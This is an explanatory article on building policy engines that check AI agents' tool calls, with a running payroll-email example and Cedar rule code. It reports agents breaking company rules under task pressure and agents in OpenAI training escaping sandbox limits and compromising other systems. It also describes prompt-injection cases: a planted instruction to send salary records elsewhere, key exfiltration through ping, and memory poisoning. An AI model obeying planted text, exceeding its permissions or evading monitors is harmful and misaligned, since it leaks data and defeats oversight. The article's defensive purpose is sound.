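# Designing a policy engine for enterprise AI: controls before, during and after inference

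## What is a policy engine, and why does it act before, during and after inference?

A policy engine is software that checks what another program is about to do against written rules and returns a decision, which other software enforces. Organisations have long used such engines to decide which employees may open which files. AI assistants that read internal documents, query databases and send email require similar decisions about which data they may read, which actions they may take, and what they may release to whom. The engine runs outside the assistant's language model, so its decisions hold whatever the model produces.

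For example, a payroll analyst named Dana asks her company's assistant to summarise last quarter's salary changes in engineering and email the summary to the outside auditor. The company labels all its data by sensitivity as Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted, and salary records are Restricted, the strictest label. The auditor may receive totals but no figures on named people. One of the files the assistant retrieves contains an instruction to send the salary records to a different address, which somebody planted without Dana's knowledge.

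### Models, agents and prompt injection

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Running a trained model is called inference. During inference, the model can draw only on what it learned in training and on its context, which contains the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), then the user's request and any documents the surrounding software has added. The context is too short to hold all of a company's files. *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses 57 earlier studies to develop a reference architecture for AI agents, in which information stored elsewhere must be moved into the context before the model can use it. For company documents, this step is called retrieval. The software usually runs a search and adds the best results next to the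 request.

A model on its own produces only text. To act, it makes a tool call by writing a structured request, such as the name of an email function with a recipient and a message. Ordinary software then runs the function and adds the result to the context. An agent is a model that does this in a loop. It receives a goal, proposes a call, reads the result and proposes the next call, until it stops. Dana's request might take a dozen such steps, and nobody at her company specified them in advance. The whole run, from her request to the last answer, is a session.

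The sentence hidden in Dana's file is a prompt injection, text that someone places in the data a model reads to make the model follow their instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the candidate for interview. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Developers solved it with parameterised queries, which set in advance which part of a query is a command and which is only a value. Language models have no equivalent. The model receives the system prompt, Dana's request and the planted sentence as one sequence of tokens and continues it.

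David C therefore compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but on this view a language model remains open to such tricks, and an injection can do roughly as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. The advice is to limit those tools with safeguards that do not rely on a language model.

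### Why a rule in the system prompt is not enforcement

The easiest way to give an assistant a rule, such as never emailing figures on named people to anyone outside the company, is to write it into the system prompt. This helps a good deal, but the rule is then just more text in the model's input, alongside the request and the retrieved files. If the model proposes a forbidden email anyway, nothing checks the email before it reaches the mail server.

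*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, measured how much it helps to put the rules in an agent's prompt. The tests used simulated business applications with working databases and tools, under rules such as a ceiling on transfers, a ban on reading other people's records or a requirement of two approvals. Every violation in the tests used a tool that the rules allowed, so the agent had to check the details of the call. When requests were written to provoke a violation, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 with no rules in its prompt carried out a forbidden call in more than 98% of episodes. With the rules in the prompt, the figure fell to 14.77% on one test set and 13.16% on another, but the agent also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Because the requests were adversarial, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. They do show that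 a person who tries to cause a violation will succeed about one time in seven, which is far too often for payroll data.

Prompt rules left more violations in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), where they reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of 300 risky cases. Those cases depended on facts missing from the model's context. For Dana's email, the missing fact might be whether the auditor's contract is still in force. Rewording the prompt can't supply that fact, but software with access to the contracts register can look it up.

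Better models make violations rarer, but a company that wants to know that a particular email cannot leave needs a check outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, because persistent attackers have so far kept finding ways around defences that depend on the model's own behaviour. It acknowledges that defences inside the model can cut successful attacks substantially, and that controls outside it take engineering effort and make the system somewhat less useful. A rule in the prompt also depends on the model's behaviour, because the model has to interpret it.

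### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem more than fifty years ago. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, which was dangerous because a user with a legitimate account could write and run any program. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel proposed leaving the programs untrusted and checking every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The panel called this idea the reference monitor and set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it.

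- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worth nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can tell whether it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied the list to a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when working on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. Anderson was just as sceptical of security by trial attack, because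 if testers fail to break in, it is still unknown whether the system is secure.

The design applies to agents almost unchanged, with the model's proposals taking the place of the user's programs, and it can fail in the same ways. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it let the network command "ping" run without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent bypass this check by reading secret keys and sending them out in the address lookup that ping performs. In the ChatGPT app for the Mac, the fault was tampering. Outside text could add an instruction to the store of remembered user preferences, which the system treated as trusted, and from then on the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server.

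A third case seems at first to count against the whole approach. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents confined to separate sandboxes found that a shared service for downloading software packages would make internet requests for them. They used it to get past the network restrictions, then compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face and a research cluster at OpenAI. No outside attacker directed them. Sceptics conclude that capable models will break out of whatever confines them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues instead that the monitor was incomplete, because it covered direct connections but not the package service. That is a fair reading, but the incident also shows how demanding the word "always" in the first requirement becomes once agents can reach large shared services.

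The need for a small, verifiable mechanism affects which kind of check the engine uses. A deterministic check is a rule in code that always gives the same decision on the same input, for example that the recipient's address must appear on the list of approved auditors. A person can read the rule and work out what it will do with any address. A classifier check is a judgement by a statistical model, for example on whether a paragraph contains a hidden instruction. It produces false negatives (violations it lets through) and false positives (legitimate items it blocks), and testers can measure its error rates only on the examples they have. The best guard that Shang and colleagues trained, a language model that judges each proposed tool call, let a forbidden call through in about 8% of hostile episodes and blocked something in 6 to 7% of harmless ones. Phi-4, a general-purpose model they prompted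 for the same job without special training, missed about 15% on the main test set and obstructed 28% of the harmless episodes.

Companies still use classifiers because many rules exist only in ordinary language, not in code. "No figures on named people" is partly such a rule, since a summary can identify a person without naming them. Deterministic checks are predictable, but they can still be wrong when they lack the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations* also tested conventional data-loss rules, which scan outgoing material for sensitive content. They caught only 37 to 44% of the violations because they responded almost entirely to cues visible in the text.

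### Who decides, who enforces, and who supplies the facts

The standard vocabulary for arranging all this comes from OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), OASIS being an industry standards body. Its starting point was an administrative nuisance. In a large company the personnel, legal, finance and IT departments each own part of the security policy, while the mail system, the remote-access gateway and many others each enforce some of it. Configuring every system separately makes any change of policy expensive and unreliable, and leaves nobody with a view of the whole. The standard therefore separates four roles:

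- The administration point is where people write the rules and make them available.
- The decision point evaluates the rules that apply to a request and returns a decision.
- The enforcement point sits in the path of the request, asks for the decision and carries it out.
- The information point supplies facts that the rules mention, such as a person's role or a file's label.

In Dana's case, the model proposes a call to the email function. A gateway in front of the mail server acts as the enforcement point. It holds the call and sends a description of it to the decision point. The decision point needs the recipient's identity and the sensitivity of the attached data, which it gets from the information point, here the company's directory and its catalogue of labels. It then returns "permit", "deny", a result indicating that no rule applies, or a result indicating that the evaluation failed.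 A permission can carry an obligation, such as removing a column or asking a manager first, and under the standard an enforcement point that cannot fulfil the obligation must refuse access. The gateway then either sends the email or drops it.

The model has none of the four roles. It makes requests, as the user's program did in 1972. One decision point can serve many enforcement points, so the same rule on salary records can govern file search, database queries and outgoing mail, whether the company writes it in XACML's notation or in a newer rule language such as Cedar. The arrangement guarantees only that the system follows the written rule, and enforcement points cannot check whether that rule expresses what the company meant.

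### Three moments at which to check

A policy engine runs checks at several points, rather than just one, because the information available and the harm it can still prevent change during a session.

Before the model receives anything, the engine has Dana's identity and role, the wording of her request, and the labels of the retrieved files, but not the actions the model will propose. This pre-processing layer can prevent leaks by keeping files out of the context. Once the model has read the salary records, only ending the session and starting again can remove their influence on what it writes next.

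The in-processing layer works while the session runs, mainly by checking each tool call. By then the model has proposed a specific action, with a function, a recipient and a message. The engine can easily refuse the call before it runs, but it can't recall an email once it is sent. Shang and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful if one forbidden call runs before the guard's first block, even if the guard blocks later calls. Information-flow control also lets the engine take into account what the model has read so far.

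The post-processing layer checks the finished text before anyone receives it, because only the finished text shows whether the summary puts a name beside a salary. The layer can redact the text, send it back or withhold it, but it cannot reverse an action the agent has already taken. The checks therefore don't always run in the order their names suggest. The agent emails the auditor's summary through a tool call in the middle of the session, so the text has to be checked before the email function runs. A design that checked only the closing reply to Dana would miss the auditor's copy.

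Research on fairness in machine learning uses the same three names with other meanings. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes a software toolkit for reducing bias, follows d'Alessandro and colleagues (2017) in using pre-processing for changes to the training data, in-processing for changes to the learning algorithm, and post-processing for changes to the predictions. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) still uses the names this way, and gives as examples weights on training examples, an adversarial model added during training, and a shifted threshold on a risk score. A policy engine's three layers all work around a model that has already been trained, and change neither the model nor its training data.

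Research on the security of language models had already applied the division to inference. In *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy*, Yao and colleagues (2023) combined instruction processing and output processing with a middle stage that inspects the model's intermediate results, such as the activity of its artificial neurons. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) adopted the scheme in *Large language models in 6G security* as prompt pre-processing, detection of abnormal behaviour and response post-processing. Both groups mainly considered services that only perform computation between receiving a prompt and returning text. An agent also makes tool calls during that stage, so the middle layer has to handle them. Lu and colleagues' scheme is closer to what a company with agents needs because it places controls on user input, retrieved data, tool execution, intermediate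 steps and output.

### Three causes of harm

Salary records can reach the wrong person from Dana's session in several ways, and a check that stops one may be useless against another.

The user may ask for more than their role allows. Dana might also request the board's pay, out of malice or because she does not know those limits. The request and the user's identity are both known before the model starts, so the policy engine can check one against the other and stop the attempt early. The hostile episodes in *AgentPolicyForge* are of this kind, with an adversary who controls only the request.

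When a file contains planted instructions, the user and the request are both innocent. A check on Dana's rights correctly passes because she is allowed to see the records. The attack is visible only in the text of the file, where a classifier may miss it, and later in a proposed email to an address unrelated to the task.

The model may also go wrong when nobody is misleading it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models in 97 simulated office scenarios. In each, a well-meaning user assigns a task that cannot be finished in full without breaking a rule, then leaves. When the user had stated the rule, the models broke it in 4.7% of runs on average. When the same rule appeared only in an internal document, they broke it in 32.2% of runs, and the most frequent violation was leaking data outside the organisation. Telling the models to finish the task,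 and sending them back to work when they stopped, raised the two rates to 8.5% and 43.6%.

Almost none of these violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. Under such pressure, 98.3% of violations of document rules came after the agent had encountered the rule, and in 87 of the 98 cases that Lee and colleagues examined more closely, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The scenarios are deliberately hard, with every approver away and no permitted way to finish, so ordinary work should produce lower rates. The rate of document-rule violations under pressure also varied widely by model, from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. None of these sessions contained malicious text, so a prompt-injection detector would have found nothing.

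A check on the action itself doesn't depend on what caused the action. If the rules forbid sending Restricted records to an unapproved address, the engine can block the email whether Dana requested it, instructions in a file prompted it, or the model produced it by mistake. The cause matters more for checks on requests and retrieved text, because those checks look for signs of a particular kind of problem.

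### The decisions in Dana's request

Her two-part request calls for at least the following decisions, each of which needs facts that the model cannot be relied on to supply.

| Layer | Decision | Facts it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | May Dana use the assistant on engineering salary records at all? | Her identity, role and department |
| Pre-processing | Which of the retrieved files may enter the context, and as individual records or only as totals? | The label of each file, the purpose of the task |
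| Pre-processing | Does a file contain text that looks like an instruction, and what should happen to that file? | The text, where it came from, who could edit it |
| In-processing | May the assistant run this payroll query, with these columns and dates? | The details of the call, Dana's own rights |
| In-processing | May it send an email to this address? | Whether the address belongs to the auditor |
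| In-processing | Does what the model has already read restrict what it may now send? | The labels and origins of everything in the context |
| In-processing | Must a person approve the email first, and who? | The sensitivity of the contents, the recipient |
| Post-processing | Does the auditor's summary give a figure on a named person, or a total over so few people that it reveals one? | The finished text, the size of each group |
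| Post-processing | If it does, should the engine redact the figure, ask for a new draft or block the email? | Whether the summary is still useful without the figure |
| Post-processing | May the reply to Dana contain more detail than the auditor's copy? | The rights of each recipient |

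## How are the rules written, and how does the engine reach a decision?

The decision point can only evaluate unambiguous rules, so a company has to write them in a formal language. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, developed an open-source language called Cedar for this purpose and now uses it to control which tools AI agents may call.

### What goes into a decision and what comes out

Every request in Cedar has four parts (Cutler, Disselkoen et al., 2024). The principal is whoever is asking, here Dana, since the assistant acts on her behalf. The action is the operation, such as sending an email, and the resource is whatever the action affects. The context holds any other facts about the request, such as the time of day. The decision, either Allow or Deny, is a function of these four parts and stored facts such as Dana's department.

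Unlike XACML, Cedar cannot attach obligations to a permission, so a company must turn each obligation into a fact that a rule can test. If a manager must approve certain emails, the rule can require a recorded approval in the context. Without that approval, the gateway receives a Deny, asks the manager, and resubmits the request with the approval added.

A Cedar rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that limits which principals, actions and resources it covers, and optional conditions introduced by "when" or "unless". The engine allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. Otherwise it denies the request, including when no rule applies (default deny).

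The order of the rules doesn't affect the engine's decision, so in a company where personnel, legal and IT each maintain some of them, nobody has to know where in a long list a new rule belongs. A new forbid rule can only reduce what the engine allows, and a new permit rule can only extend it.

### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control gives permissions to roles and then assigns people to the roles. When an administrator makes Dana a payroll analyst, she gets all the permissions of that role. Auditors like this because they can easily list who holds each role. It becomes clumsy when permissions depend on several things, because the company then needs a separate role for each combination, such as payroll analysts in engineering and payroll analysts in sales.

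Attribute-based access control compares facts about the person, the resource and the circumstances. One rule can let every payroll analyst query the salaries of the departments assigned to them, however many departments there are. But the rule depends on accurate records. If nobody updates Dana's list of departments when she changes jobs, the engine will keep applying the old list without any sign of a problem.

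Cedar supports both, and most useful rules mix them. The source of each fact also matters. Dana's role comes from the company's login system, which the model can't alter, but the recipient's address comes from the model's proposed call and may be wrong or planted. A rule can safely check the address against a trusted list, but it should never rely on the model's output to establish that the address belongs to the auditor.

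### Three rules for Dana's request

The following rules cover the payroll query and the email. For an email, the resource is the recipient. A separate check of the message text sets the fact "namesPeople" to true if the message gives salary figures for named people.

```
// Query rule
permit (
  principal in Role::"PayrollAnalyst",
  action == Action::"QueryPayroll",
  resource is SalaryTable
)
when { principal.departments.contains(resource.department) };

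// Auditor rule
permit (
  principal in Role::"PayrollAnalyst",
  action == Action::"SendEmail",
  resource in Recipients::"ExternalAuditor"
);

// Named-figures rule
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"SendEmail",
  resource
)
when { context.namesPeople }
unless { resource in Recipients::"PayrollStaff" };
```

When the assistant proposes to query the engineering salaries, the engine finds that Dana is a payroll analyst and that engineering is one of her departments, so the query rule applies. Because no forbid rule covers queries, the result is Allow. The result for the email depends on what the model proposes.

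| Proposed email | Auditor rule | Named-figures rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals to the auditor | Applies | Does not apply | Allow |
| Named figures to the auditor | Applies | Applies | Deny |
| Named figures to the planted address | Does not apply | Applies | Deny |
| Totals to the planted address | Does not apply | Does not apply | Deny |
| Any text to the auditor, when the check for names has not run | Applies | Fails with an error | Allow |

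In the last row, the email goes out unchecked because a forbid rule refers to a missing fact. When a Cedar rule does this, its evaluation fails and the engine ignores the rule, as *How We Built Cedar* explains (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024). This is harmless for a permit rule, because the request only loses a possible permission, but ignoring a forbid rule removes a protection.

Cedar's validator guards against this. It compares the rules with a schema, a list of the types, attributes and actions that exist, and rejects any rule that reads an optional fact without first testing that the fact is present. This protection holds only for requests that conform to the schema, so a company should check requests too. The company can also move the condition into the auditor rule by adding "when { context has namesPeople && !context.namesPeople }". If the fact is missing, no permit rule then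 applies, and the engine refuses the request.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, follows the same principle. For approval requirements, its compiler prioritizes preconditions, which block a call until a required fact is present, over prohibitions, which let the call through when the fact is missing.

### Cedar and Rego

The main alternative to Cedar is Rego, the language of the general-purpose engine Open Policy Agent (OPA). Rego derives from Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, and its rules can search nested data, combine lists and count the results. Cedar's operators compare values, test membership and do simple arithmetic, but Cutler and colleagues list none that counts the members of a set. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) illustrates this difference with a rule that requires a quorum of current approvals. Rego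 could express the counting, but Cedar needed an adapter to filter and count the approvals before requesting a decision. This puts part of the rule in ordinary code, which Cedar's analysis tools do not examine.

Policy evaluation ends in both Cedar and Rego, because Cedar has no general loops and OPA rejects Rego rules that refer back to themselves. A Rego rule can still iterate over large collections or call another service over the network, so its running time is harder to predict. In a 2024 comparison, Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, measured Cedar as 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego on three example applications with random inputs. This difference should seldom decide the choice for an AI assistant, because a session spends seconds waiting for the model. Cedar's engine took about ten microseconds per decision in Disselkoen and colleagues' tests, so even a decision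 eighty times slower would take less than a millisecond.

A better reason to prefer Cedar is that its rules can be analysed automatically. Its designers left out features so that a program could translate any set of rules into logical formulas that a solver can always decide. According to Cutler and colleagues, no earlier authorisation language had a translation that was sound, complete and decidable. A company whose rules mostly compare roles, labels, amounts and recipients loses little by accepting Cedar's limits. If many of a company's rules count or combine records, Rego will express them more directly, but the company will have to rely more on testing.

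The small language also makes the engine easier to verify, and verifiability was Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor. Disselkoen and colleagues wrote an 897-line model of Cedar's evaluator and authoriser in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. They proved that the model denies requests by default, that forbid rules override permit rules, that the order of the rules doesn't matter and that evaluation always ends. They did not prove the production code correct. It is a separate program in Rust, which they test against the Lean model every day on millions of random inputs. They found four bugs in the validator through the proofs and 21 more across the system through random testing.

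### What automated analysis finds

People who review rules by reading them tend to check each rule on its own and miss what happens when rules combine. Cedar's analysis tool translates the rules into a formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. To compare two versions of a rule set, the tool has the solver search for a request that one version allows and the other denies. If the solver finds one, the rule author gets a concrete example of the difference. If it proves that none exists, the versions are equivalent for every possible request, which no number of test cases could establish.

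AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples from a retailer's customer-service agent. AgentCore is Amazon's service for running agents, and its gateway applies Cedar rules to their tool calls. One rule permits refunds for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". No customer has two tiers, so the rule can never apply, and whoever wrote it presumably meant "or". Another rule permits a bulk discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which covers every order.

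Some errors appear only when rules are combined. For example, a permit rule allows refunds under $100 for Gold customers, while a forbid rule blocks refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but the permit rule never has any effect because the forbid rule always overrides it.

The most instructive example is a change to the retailer's bulk discount rule, which permits discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only when the quantity also exceeds 200. The added condition narrows the exception, so the rule permits discounts on more orders than before, even though it looks stricter. For example, an order for 73 units of a limited-edition product now gets the discount, which the old version refused. Cedar's analysis reports that the new version is more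 permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds.

Dana's company could make the same mistake by adding "and the email has an attachment" to the conditions of the named-figures rule. That forbid rule would then not apply to an email with names and salaries in its body but no attachment. A company can prevent this by running the comparison on every change and requiring a second person to approve any change that widens access.

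### From a policy document to code

Most companies already have rules, but lawyers and managers wrote them in documents for people to read. Translating them into code by hand is slow, so several systems have a language model draft the code. In AgentCore, an administrator describes a rule in English and a model writes it in Cedar. Ordinary software builds a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools, and the validator rejects any draft that refers to a tool or parameter that doesn't exist. Logical analysis then checks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, and the errors are sent back to the model to correct. AWS reports that this loop significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

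Yu and colleagues measured the errors a model made when extracting rules from the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. They checked every candidate rule against the list of tools, and the checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline's rules and 13% of the shop's. All of the defective rules named real tools, so a check for invented names would have missed them.

For example, the instruction to authenticate the customer first became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past authentication. Another rule would have required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status. A larger, more capable model made two of the same kinds of error, including an authentication rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

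Some rules are structurally sound but wrong. In a telecoms test, the policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model's rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying the rules over recorded sessions in which an unguarded agent had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Replay needs no extra model calls, and a company with logs from a trial period can do the same.

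With these checks, the share of data-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The remaining violations show that usable rules can still be incomplete.

A high blocking rate can be misleading. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, generated Cedar rules from an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent, using a second model to judge whether each draft matched the text. When they replayed recorded sessions, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the sessions in which the agent tried to write to a record. They take this as evidence of wide coverage, but many of the sessions were ordinary tasks with no attacker, and they did not measure how much legitimate work the rules would still allow. One of the rules that fired most often required confirmation before any write.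 An agent that asks for confirmation might satisfy that rule, but one that cannot ask would be unable to update any record.

### ToolGuard and VeriGuard

Two research systems generate program code, whereas AgentCore generates Cedar. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) presents one of them, IBM's ToolGuard. A model first reads the policy document, assigns each statement to the tools it concerns, and adds examples of compliant and forbidden calls. A person can review the result. A model then turns the examples into tests and writes a guard function for each tool, revising it until it passes the tests or the attempts run out. During a session, the guard runs just before its tool and, if it finds a violation, stops the call and returns an explanation to the agent.

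Each step introduces errors. The best mapping, by GPT-4o, found on average 77% of the policy passages relevant to a tool. Its F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, was 0.80, but fell to between 0.65 and 0.73 when Zwerdling and colleagues added irrelevant policy text, which is common in real company manuals. Guards generated from a human-written mapping passed 82% of 61 hand-written tests, while guards generated from the automatic mapping passed 75%.

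Even so, the guards helped. Zwerdling and colleagues used 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and ran each task ten times. With the guards, the average success rate rose from 45% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks the agent handled correctly in all ten runs rose from five to eleven. Reminding the agent of the policy before every action, without blocking anything, raised that number only to six. The test covered a single, fairly short policy, and a guard on tool calls cannot catch an agent's failure to make a required call. ToolGuard has since become a beta component of Langflow, a tool for building agents, according to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*.

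*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a Google project, goes further and tries to prove the code correct. A model writes a policy function and formal constraints on it. The system asks the user about ambiguities, runs automatically generated tests, and then passes the function to a program verifier called Nagini, which tries to prove that whenever the stated preconditions hold before the function runs, the stated postconditions hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work.

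On a benchmark of attacks against agents, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded on average without a defence, depending on the model, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A simpler baseline, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack but obstructed more legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of their tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the model judge. VeriGuard also made every decision correctly on a benchmark of access to patient databases, and 95% to 97% of decisions correctly on a benchmark of web tasks.

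These results provide little evidence about the value of the proof itself. Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, and attack success reached zero before they added formal verification. A proof may still catch rare errors that a benchmark doesn't contain. But it covers only the function, not the language model that extracts the function's inputs during a session. If the model misreads the recipient of Dana's email, a correct function will approve the wrong address. A gateway that reads the recipient directly from the structured tool call avoids this weakness.

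### Whether a rule means what its author intended

A validator can check that a rule refers to real tools, and a solver can check that it is consistent with other rules, but neither can check that the rule does what the company wanted. Suppose the payroll department meant analysts to see only the salaries in their own departments. A rule that lets any analyst see salaries in any department can still pass both checks.

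Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, try to narrow this gap by fixing the intended meaning before the model writes the final rules. A person or another model first approves short statements that each cover one requirement. The system combines these into lower and upper limits, which define the requests that the final rules must allow and those they must not allow. A model then writes the rules, and a solver checks them against these limits. On 200 cases with a known correct answer, the rules matched that answer exactly in 89.0%, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the rules directly.

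In 19 cases the finished rules passed every check against the limits but still differed from the correct answer. In all 19 the limits themselves were wrong, and in most they required access that the correct rules denied. More powerful verification would not have helped, because it would have checked the rules against the same faulty limits. Human attention is therefore best spent on the plain statements of what the company wants, ideally with concrete requests attached, such as Dana's request to email the total for a department with only two employees.

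*LEANGUARD* (2026) shows the same limit. It checks tool calls against rules written in Lean, with a proof that the checking procedure matches its formal definition. In customer-service tests with five models, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the rules forbade, and guarded agents made none. In a separate test with malicious requests, 5.9% of attacks still succeeded, down from 57.9%. Attacks that get past such a guard must use calls that the rules allow, or text alone.

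### Which rules can become code

Rules about amounts, roles, recipients and recorded approvals depend on facts that software can look up. Other rules require judgement, whatever language they are written in. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) sorted the requirements in three agent benchmarks, covering customer service, an in-car assistant and medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements that applied to the agents' behaviour. For 88 of those 93, a simple mechanism was enough, usually a check on the arguments of a tool call. A model had written the medical policy, and the share of rules that code can enforce may be different in a real company.

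The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone and style, unsupported statements, the order of steps in a conversation, and terms that need common sense. Hong and colleagues point out that a company can sometimes replace a vague rule with a checkable one. For example, an airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks, which is open to interpretation. The company could instead block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The new rule is cruder, and some customers with a fair request will fail the check, so someone has to decide whether the added certainty justifies that.

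Dana's company might sort its own rules as follows.

| Written rule | What decides it | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts may query salaries only in their own departments | Role, department | Cedar or Rego rule |
| Payments above a set amount need a second approval | Amount, recorded approval | Cedar or Rego rule |
| Audit material goes only to the appointed auditor | Recipient, contracts register | Cedar or Rego rule |
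| No salary figures on named people leave the company | The text and the staff directory | Name matching and a classifier, with a rule that acts on the result |
| Do not reveal confidential strategy | The meaning of the text | Labels on known strategy papers, and a classifier or a person for the rest |
| Keep a neutral tone | The wording | A model that reviews the draft |

A single written rule, such as one covering "confidential strategy", may need two kinds of check. A deterministic rule can block every document labelled as strategy, but a paraphrase in a new email has no label, and only a reader or a classifier might recognise it. Classifiers can also supply inputs to ordinary rules, such as a content-safety score, though the score can be wrong. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a newer language, Dogwood, whose rules can use such a score or earlier events in the session.

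Some rules depend on facts about the conversation, such as whether the user really agreed to an action. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a language model to check these rules by reading the whole dialogue. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt the system for comparison, it lengthened simulated sessions by 74% on average, whereas their own deterministic checks took microseconds. That is a good reason for a company to use model judges only for rules that deterministic checks can't handle.

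### A second implementation: the Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes seven packages, which cover policy, identity, auditing and emergency shutdown. The policy engine accepts rules in Cedar, Rego or YAML (a plain format for configuration files) and checks each action before it runs. Microsoft reports a delay of under 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of decisions. This excludes any time a person or a classifier needs to supply a fact.

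The toolkit attaches to existing agent software as middleware, code that runs between the agent's proposed tool call and the tool. In Siddique (2026), *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, a sample loan assistant has tools to check a credit score, look up rates and approve a small loan, but its list of permitted tools includes only the first two. The middleware therefore blocks any call to the approval tool, whatever the model writes.

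This middleware runs in the same process as the agent, while AgentCore's gateway stands between the agent and remote tools. This makes the toolkit easy to install and avoids a network call, but an agent that can run arbitrary code in that process might be able to alter the check. Anderson requires the monitor to be tamper-proof, which is a reason to use a separate gateway for payroll data, or at least to strictly isolate any code the agent runs.

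The settings matter as much as the engine. In "soft block" mode, the engine lets an unplanned action proceed, raises an alert and lowers the agent's trust score. If the action were an email to the planted address, this would be too late. Microsoft advertises deterministic enforcement against all ten risks on a list by the security organisation OWASP, yet the defence it lists against attempts to redirect an agent's goal is an intent classifier. Siddique warns that the article's sample policies are illustrations and not ready for production, so a company that installs the toolkit still has to write its own rules.

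## How does the engine learn how sensitive a piece of data is?

A rule about Restricted data works only if the engine can identify which data is Restricted. The engine either reads a sensitivity label stored with the data beforehand or infers the label from the text when the text arrives.

### Stored and inferred labels

A stored label is usually in a file's properties or in a catalogue of databases. The author may choose it when saving the file, the folder may supply a default, or a scanner may assign labels across the company's files. Authors forget to choose a label, people save files in the wrong folder, and scanners make the errors described below. A location's label also may not apply to its contents. According to Microsoft's documentation, files and messages in Microsoft 365 do not inherit the label of the site or team that contains them. A summary of chat messages from a Confidential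 team therefore won't show that label.

Much of what a model reads has no stored label, such as text that Dana pastes into her request or an email from before the company introduced labels. The engine has to run detectors on this text before it enters the context. A company can also classify some of it in advance. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control in Purview, Microsoft's data-protection software. It would keep unlabelled files and emails out of the Cowork assistant's answers if an earlier classification had found them sensitive. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027.

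When a stored label and a detector disagree, the engine should use the stricter result. If a detector finds nothing sensitive in a file, that is weak evidence that the file is harmless, so the engine should never use it to lower a label that the payroll department set.

### Four labels, and which one a mixed document gets

Dana's company might define its labels by the harm that would follow if an outsider read the data.

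| Label | Harm if an outsider reads it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public | None, because the company has published it | A press release |
| Internal | Minor inconvenience | An office seating plan |
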